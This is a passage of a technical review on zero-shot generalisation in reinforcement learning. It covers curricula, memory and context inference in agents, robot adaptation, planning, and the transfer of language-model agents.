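Liu and Chen tested PATH with a two-legged robot that walks over simulated terrain with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. They drew 1,000 test terrains at random from the full range and averaged the results over five training runs per method.

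| Training method | Average return | Terrains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random terrains | 9.94 | 1% |
| PLR | 15.39 | 2% |
| ACCEL | 18.14 | 4% |
| PATH | 42.95 | 11% |

PATH solved 11% of the terrains, nearly three times as many as ACCEL. Some of the rest may be impossible for any walker, so 11% could be closer to the best achievable result than it seems.

These results mainly show that PATH made the task learnable. The agents trained on random terrains were tested on terrains from the same distribution, so their 1% result can hardly be due to a generalisation gap. They failed to learn, presumably because most random terrains were far too hard for untrained agents. Testing whether PATH also improves generalisation would require comparing agents that perform equally well on the same training terrains.

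In the mazes, PATH solved 99.4% of the 1,000 new levels, but it chose paths at random throughout, so regret played no part in that result. On the walking task, where the software switched to choosing by PVL, the full method solved more test terrains than either stage alone. PVL can therefore be useful despite its weak relation to regret, at least once the agent has worked through many easier terrains.

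PATH depends on the designer to rank the scenarios by difficulty. Liu and Chen report that it copes with some errors in that ranking, which suggests that a rough progression is enough. The order is obvious for stumps and gaps, but less so in air combat. In the F-16 experiment, the enemies' tactic seems to have mattered much more than their number, though a designer might well have guessed that two enemies would be harder to beat than one.

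### Did fixed opponents cause overfitting?

In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, Li, Liu and Gao (2026) argue that agents overfit when they always train against the same opponents. Their agents fly in pairs against other pairs and fight with missiles beyond visual range. Each agent observes 19 numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the nearest enemy, and chooses one of ten commands, such as climbing or firing.

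The opponents come from a pool that starts with a single rule-based policy. An opponent's difficulty is its win rate against that policy, and the learner mostly meets opponents near a target difficulty. Whenever the learner wins more than half of its fights against the rule-based policy, the software adds a copy of the learner to the pool and raises the target by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.8.

This is a questionable measure of difficulty, because an aircraft that exploits one flaw in the rule-based policy could count as a difficult opponent and still be easy for others to beat. The Go program that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs is a similar case.

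Li and colleagues also trained a version without the curriculum, always against opponents of the same difficulty. It reached a high win rate in training, which they attribute to overfitting to a single strategy, but an agent that had learned to fight well would also win often. Its win rate can't be compared with that of the version with the curriculum, which faced different opponents that kept getting harder. Only a test against new opponents could reveal overfitting, and they report no such test for the version without the curriculum.

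They did hold a tournament, in which their full method fought 1,000 simulated battles against each of several other learning algorithms and came out ahead. But all the other algorithms had also trained against the curriculum's opponents, so the result shows the advantage of the rest of the method, not the effect of the curriculum. The rest of the method includes an evolutionary search for better policies and the reuse of valuable past fights.

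The claim about fixed opponents may still be right, and the cyber defence specialists whom Hicks and colleagues consulted expect the same problem in their field. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' regret-based training also helped some agents on unusual levels. But that result concerns how often the agent meets each kind of level, and training against a pool of past opponents adds variety as well as an order.

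To separate the effect of variety from that of order, an experiment would need three agents trained for the same number of fights. One would always face the rule-based policy, one would follow the curriculum, and one would face the curriculum's finished pool of opponents in random order. All three would then fight opponents that none of them had faced. If the agent with the fixed opponent did much worse than the other two, despite winning easily in training, Li and colleagues would be right about overfitting. Order would matter only if the curriculum agent beat the new opponents more often than the random-order agent did.

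## Do memory and reasoning narrow the gap?

Training on varied scenarios or with a curriculum won't help a reactive agent tell apart two test worlds that look the same but need different actions. An agent that remembers what has happened so far in the episode may be able to work out which one it is in.

### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose that half of the test worlds need action A and half need action B, and that nothing the agent observes shows which kind it is in. After a wrong action it can try again, but its observation is the same as before. A reactive policy that always chooses A succeeds in 50% of the worlds, however many tries it gets. A reactive policy that picks A or B with equal probability each time succeeds in 50% on the first try and in $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%, within five tries. An agent that remembers its first failure switches to the other action, so it succeeds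 in every world by the second try.

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that learned agents face this problem even when each world is fully visible. In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. With enough practice it can learn to read the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if it reads fewer than 95% of them correctly, peeking would work better.

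A robot that can't reliably read the map is in the same position as one that can't see where the otters are, even though the map contains the answer. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this. Many possible worlds are consistent with what an agent experienced in training. Their model treats each test episode as a random draw from these worlds, weighted by how probable the training experience makes them, and the agent isn't told which one it got. This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see the whole state. They call it an "epistemic POMDP" because the hidden part is what the agent doesn't know about its world. If the weights are right, a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return at test time. The best policy generally needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which world the agent is in. The best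 reactive policy may have to randomise its actions.

One experiment tested the idea with pictures of clothing. The agent guesses what a picture shows until it is right and loses a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when it was wrong on a new picture it repeated the mistake at every step. Two modified agents performed just as well in training and better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the answers from most to least likely.

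The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is. If answer $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$ and a reactive policy gives it with probability $\pi_i$, the average number of mistakes is

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\pi_i} - 1,$$

which is smallest when $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i}$. With two possible answers at 90% and 10%, the policy should give the likelier one 75% of the time, and it then makes 0.6 mistakes on average. An agent that remembers its guesses makes 0.1. A fixed policy that always gives the likelier answer makes 2 if the episode ends after 20 guesses, because it is wrong all 20 times in a tenth of the episodes.

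An agent in a maze should move decisively where the maze resembles its training mazes and wander only where it is unsure. Adding the same randomness everywhere doesn't produce this behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods for making policies more random can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Their argument may also explain why greedy policies in miner scored below random play.

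Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on different but overlapping random selections of the training levels. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives to each action, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If three policies always go left and one always goes right, the combined policy chooses each direction half the time. Training penalises each policy for straying too far from the combined one.

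After training on 200 Procgen levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO on unseen levels of maze, heist and dodgeball, and about the same in bigfish. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's test return fell during training until it was worse than the untrained policy's, while LEEP avoided this decline. LEEP's four policies are memoryless, so its advantage came from acting less predictably where they disagreed. The results don't show how much memory would have added.

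### When one policy can't suit every world

*Contextualize Me* (2022) states that a single policy can be optimal in two contexts only if there is no conflict state, meaning a state that the agent can reach in both contexts but where the best actions differ. In the paper's example, an action that earns 10 in one context earns only 1 in another, either because it leads to a different state or because the reward in the same state has changed. A policy that receives only the current state can't respond to either change. The paper therefore concludes that an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist for every set of contexts only if the policy also receives the context as input.

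A reactive policy can still be optimal when its observations reveal the context, for example if icy ground always looks different from dry ground.

The loss from a conflict can be large. In *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022) study policies that can use the current state and the step number but not the history, in worlds where the total reward per episode is at most 1. They construct sets of worlds with opposite best actions in which any such policy, however it was trained, falls short of the best return by at least 0.5 on average. The example with actions A and B has the same shortfall if the agent gets only one try.

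One step of memory can be enough to resolve a conflict. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, consider a system with one number $x_t$ as its state, which a controller should keep near zero with its input $u_t$:

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \ \text{or}\ -1.1.$$

Without control, the state's distance from zero grows by 10% at every step. A memoryless linear controller sets $u_t = kx_t$, so the next state is $(a+k)x_t$. When $a = 1.1$, the state shrinks only if $k$ is between −2.1 and −0.1. When $a = -1.1$, it shrinks only if $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1, so no single $k$ works for both values of $a$.

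The controller $u_t = -0.21x_{t-1}$, which uses only the previous state, stabilises both systems. The present state is roughly $a$ times the previous one, so whether their signs match shows which system is being controlled. The controller therefore pushes the state towards zero without calculating $a$. If the state starts at 1 and there are no disturbances, its distance from zero falls to 0.64 after five steps and 0.29 after ten in both systems. Without control, it would grow to 1.61 and 2.59.

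Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, examine how much a policy with memory can recover in general. They assume that one of the designer's $M$ simulators matches reality exactly and that training finds the history-dependent policy with the highest average return over all of them. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other in an average of at most $D$ steps. The policy's regret in the real world, over an episode of $H$ steps, is then at most of the order

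$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}.$$

Apart from the logarithm, this bound grows with the square root of the episode's length $H$. If the episode is 100 times as long, the bound on total regret is about 10 times as large, and the bound on regret per step is about a tenth as large. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in its response to at least one action in some state, regret grows even more slowly, as a power of $\log H$. Without memory, the worst-case regret can grow in proportion to $H$, so a longer episode doesn't reduce the regret per step.

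Memory also helps only if the agent trains in varied worlds, because an agent trained in just one gains nothing from learning to tell worlds apart.

The assumption about $D$ fits a robot arm much better than air combat, because the arm can usually return to an earlier position. A fighter that fires its last missile too early can't get it back, and one that has been shot down can't try another tactic. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the regret can grow in proportion to $H$ even for a policy with memory.

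Designers can also discard the context before training starts. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from recordings instead of practising. Recordings pooled from several worlds without labels look like recordings from a single average world. In the paper's example with two worlds and three actions, two of the actions always earn 1 in the pooled data and the third always earns 0. A policy that chooses between the first two earns 0 on average across the real worlds, while the third action would earn 0.5. The data are misleading because each of the first two actions was recorded only in the world where it works, and the third only in the world where it fails. Wang and colleagues keep the recordings from each world separate during training, which allows them to prove limits on the loss. Their finished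 policy is still reactive, though, and aims only for the best average return.

### Robots that estimate their own dynamics

A walking robot can't directly observe how slippery the ground is, but its recent movements provide evidence. *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation, 2021) used this evidence to control a four-legged robot trained entirely in simulation.

The training had two stages. In the first, the walking policy received the robot's state, its previous action and a summary of the simulated conditions. A network produced this summary by compressing 17 values, including the load, friction and motor strength, into eight numbers. A real robot cannot access the 17 values, so in the second stage another network learned to estimate the eight numbers from the states and actions of the last half-second. During this stage, the robot walked using this network's imperfect estimates, so the training data,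 as with DAgger, included situations caused by the system's own errors.

They then tested the system in simulation with slightly wider ranges of conditions than in training, such as loads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6. Conditions could also change during an episode. The table gives each method's success rate, averaged over three trained policies that were each tested in 1,000 episodes.

| Method | Success (%) |
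|---|---|
| Policy receives a summary of the true conditions | 76.2 |
| Policy receives the summary estimated from recent movement (RMA) | 73.5 |
| Policy trained with domain randomisation, no summary | 62.4 |
| Policy receives estimates of the physical values themselves | 56.5 |
| RMA's walking policy without the estimator | 52.1 |
| Policy's summary optimised with 40,000 samples from the test conditions | 41.7 |

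The estimator recovered 11.1 of the 13.8 points between the randomised policy and the one given the true conditions. The randomised policy is the fairest reactive comparison because RMA's walking policy had learned to depend on a summary, so it did badly without one.

Estimating the physical values themselves worked worse than estimating nothing. *RMA* argues that exact values are hard to predict and often unnecessary. A heavy load and weak motors might require much the same change in gait, so the robot can walk well without knowing which it has.

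Not every form of memory helped. When the researchers gave a single walking policy the recent history directly, without a separate estimator, it moved unnaturally and performed poorly in simulation.

The real robot crossed foam and a mattress in every trial and stepped down 15 centimetres in 80% of trials. It could carry up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate. Without the estimator, it rarely fell under loads above 8 kilograms but stopped moving forward. Each condition had at most five trials. To avoid damaging the robot, the researchers compared RMA only with the manufacturer's controller and the version without the estimator. The evidence that RMA outperforms a well-trained reactive policy therefore comes from the simulated tests.

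### Telling the agent its context

An agent that receives the true context may still do worse than one that has to infer it. The extra input shouldn't lower the best achievable performance, since the agent could ignore it, but training doesn't necessarily find the best policy that the inputs allow.

*Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ndir, Biedenkapp and Awad, 2024) compares four kinds of agent. The first received no context, and the second received the true context value as an additional input. The third used a network that had already learned to summarise past events by predicting what would happen next. The fourth, the paper's own method, trains the summarising network together with the policy, so that the summary keeps what matters for choosing actions. The table shows the area under the curve of returns during training,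 averaged over ten runs. A higher number means the agent learned faster, reached a higher return, or both.

| Task and hidden quantity | No context | True context | Summary learned first | Summary learned with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, time between steps | 287,170 | 283,847 | 285,018 | 285,528 |
| Swinging up a pendulum, its length | −115,649 | −80,745 | −108,771 | −78,892 |
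| Driving up a hill, engine power | 1,722 | 1,104,599 | 103,512 | 510,677 |
| Walking on four legs, torso mass | 57,552 | −20,673 | 53,651 | 62,282 |

Receiving the true context helped greatly in the hill task. Engine power could be negative there, so the same command sometimes pushed the car the other way, as with the reversed control stick. In the walking task, however, the agent that received the true mass did far worse than the one that received nothing. The reason isn't clear from the figures. The network may have handled the extra input poorly, or the right gait may depend so little on the mass that the agent didn't need it.

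These results come from the training worlds, so they measure learning, not the generalisation gap. Ndir and colleagues report that their method also generalised better than earlier ways of inferring context. They add that *Contextualize Me*, which tested agents in new contexts, found that direct access to the context didn't always help.

An inferred context may even work better than the true one outside the training range. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) report that their agent, DALI, often beat agents that received the true context when the test values lay outside this range. A plausible reason is that a gravity value beyond the range is an unfamiliar input, while a summary of recent movement may still resemble summaries from training. They also report gains of up to 96.4% over agents that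 received no context, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

DALI extends DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its world and trains in imagined episodes. DreamerV3 has a recurrent memory, but Röder and colleagues argue that this memory has to store positions, noise and context in the same limited space, so information about gravity or friction can be lost or picked up late. DALI therefore adds a separate network that summarises only a short window of recent observations and actions and learns to predict the next observation. When the researchers changed a part of the summary that represented gravity, objects in the imagined episodes fell correspondingly faster or slower.

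All of these agents have to act before they have any evidence. In Ndir and colleagues' method, the summary at the first step of a test episode is all zeros. This matters little if the episode is long and early mistakes are harmless, but a robot that starts on ice may fall before it has enough data to recognise ice.

### Spending time to find out

Ordinary behaviour doesn't always reveal the context. A fighter pilot in an unfamiliar aircraft might make a hard turn early on to learn how it handles, and an agent with memory could do the same. The turn has a downside, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how long the agent can use what it learns.

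Suppose an episode has $H$ decisions, each earning 1 if the action is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two kinds of world are equally common and need opposite actions. A fixed policy earns $H/2$ on average. An agent that uses its first $k$ decisions for a test that earns nothing, and then always acts correctly, earns $H - k$. The test therefore increases the average reward when $H$ is greater than $2k$. With a test of five decisions, the agent earns 95 instead of 50 when the episode has 100 decisions, but only 3 instead of 4 when it has eight.

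The zookeeper robot explores in this way when it peeks. Training in familiar worlds gives an agent little reason to learn to explore, because checking wastes time when the agent already knows the right action. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best policy at test time may take actions that are not optimal in any of the possible worlds.

Ye and colleagues analyse what an agent can gain from $K$ whole episodes in the test world. During training, their algorithm collects a small set of policies that together suit most of the worlds it may meet. In the test world, it tries these policies and eliminates those that do not fit. Its total regret is at most of order $\sqrt{C K}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $C$ measures the complexity of the distribution of worlds. The comparable bound for an agent without prior training also grows with the number of states and actions, which may be very large.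 This approach is close to further learning in the test world, so it is not strictly zero-shot transfer.

Prior training has a limited advantage when the agent has plenty of time in the test world. Ye and colleagues prove that in some hard cases even exact knowledge of the distribution of worlds reduces total regret by at most a constant factor once $K$ is large enough. Experience from other worlds is therefore most valuable when the agent has only a few attempts, as in combat.

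### Planning in an unfamiliar layout

A planner, which predicts the results of its actions with a model of the world, could do well in a new maze because the rules of movement stay the same and it can use them to work out a new route. A reactive policy would need to have already learned responses that happen to be right at the new junctions.

In the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) developed planning agents to improve generalisation. The first plans each time it makes a decision, using an attention mechanism to consider only the few parts of the scene that matter for its current aim. Zhao reports that this significantly improved generalisation beyond the training tasks. A second agent, Skipper, divides a long task into shorter ones by choosing intermediate states to reach. Zhao trained it on as few as 50 environments and found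 it robust when the test environments differed from those in training.

Dividing a task can help because errors in a learned model accumulate. If each predicted step has a 98% chance of being right, every step is right in about 67% of 20-step plans and about 90% of five-step plans. An agent that reaches an intermediate state can observe where it really is and plan again from there.

Many planning agents use a network to generate intermediate states to aim for, and Zhao found that most of these agents accept its output without checking whether the states can be reached. Some of the states are permanently impossible, and others can't be reached from the agent's present situation. For example, a fighter agent might plan to get behind an enemy with a turn its aircraft can't make. Zhao calls the resulting behaviour "delusional" and trains a separate network to estimate whether a state is feasible,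 so that the agent can reject those that aren't. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agents.

Planning reduces the need to learn a response to every situation, but it adds a learned model that can also fail in new situations. KataGo often lost to the ring attack even though its search had perfect knowledge of the rules, which a planner in the physical world lacks.

### Language-model agents

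An agent built on a large language model usually receives a text record of the episode so far and can write out its reasoning before it acts, so it has both the memory and the reasoning that a reactive agent lacks. It also starts with broad knowledge from its original training, so researchers often measure transfer by comparing its score on a new task before and after it trains on a different one. A lower score afterwards means the training damaged an ability the model already had.

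Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared two ways of training such agents. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own answers and is rewarded for those that a program marks correct. One task was a card game in which the model uses arithmetic to make 24 from four card values. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating city streets, where the agent trained with compass directions such as "north" and was tested with relative ones such as "left".

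The table gives results for the text-only versions with the changed rules. The scores are the percentage of card games solved and the percentage of correct navigation steps.

| Task | Before further training | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Navigation | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |

SFT almost eliminated the agent's ability to navigate with the new commands. The instructions stated the rule in force, but the model failed to use it. A model that copies answers produced under a single rule can get them all right without using the stated rule, much as the CoinRun agents could succeed without attending to the coin.

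Reinforcement learning improved the scores under the changed rules, though the agent still solved only 15% of the card games. Reinforcement learning also depended on an initial round of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), without which the model didn't give its answers in a usable form, but continuing with SFT harmed transfer.

The card game also gives some evidence about memory. The model could see its earlier attempts and the checking program's feedback before it tried again. The score under the changed rule rose by about 6 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, and by about half a point when training allowed only one. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' argument that an agent should use its failures to choose what to try next, although more rounds also give the model more practice and computation.

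These tests changed one rule within a familiar task. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained language-model agents by reinforcement learning in one kind of environment and tested them in entirely different ones. The amount of information the agent had to process in each state and the difficulty of planning in the training environment both correlated strongly with better transfer. The researchers estimated planning difficulty from how often an agent reached the goal before training and how many steps it took.

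Realism and similarity of wording mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a simple grid puzzle about pushing boxes, prepared agents better for a text-based simulation of science experiments than training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks are more realistic. A designer who chose the training environment by its resemblance to the target would probably have picked ALFWorld, the worse option.

A correlation across a few environments can't establish what causes transfer, since the environments differ in many ways. The researchers therefore also increased the amount of information in the states directly, by adding small details that had nothing to do with the goal. This improved transfer without altering the task. The method resembles domain randomisation, but the agent has to learn what to ignore in a text description instead of an image or a physical simulation.

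Preparation before reinforcement learning also affected transfer. An initial stage of supervised fine-tuning, or additional training on a mixture of tasks, helped the agent keep its abilities in the domains covered but weakened transfer to other domains. An agent can therefore appear to generalise well if the test uses domains from its preparation.

Allowing step-by-step reasoning during reinforcement learning didn't always improve the score in the training environment, but it was crucial for preserving performance elsewhere. A designer who looked only at the training score might turn reasoning off to save computation and not notice the loss until the agent was tested on a new task.
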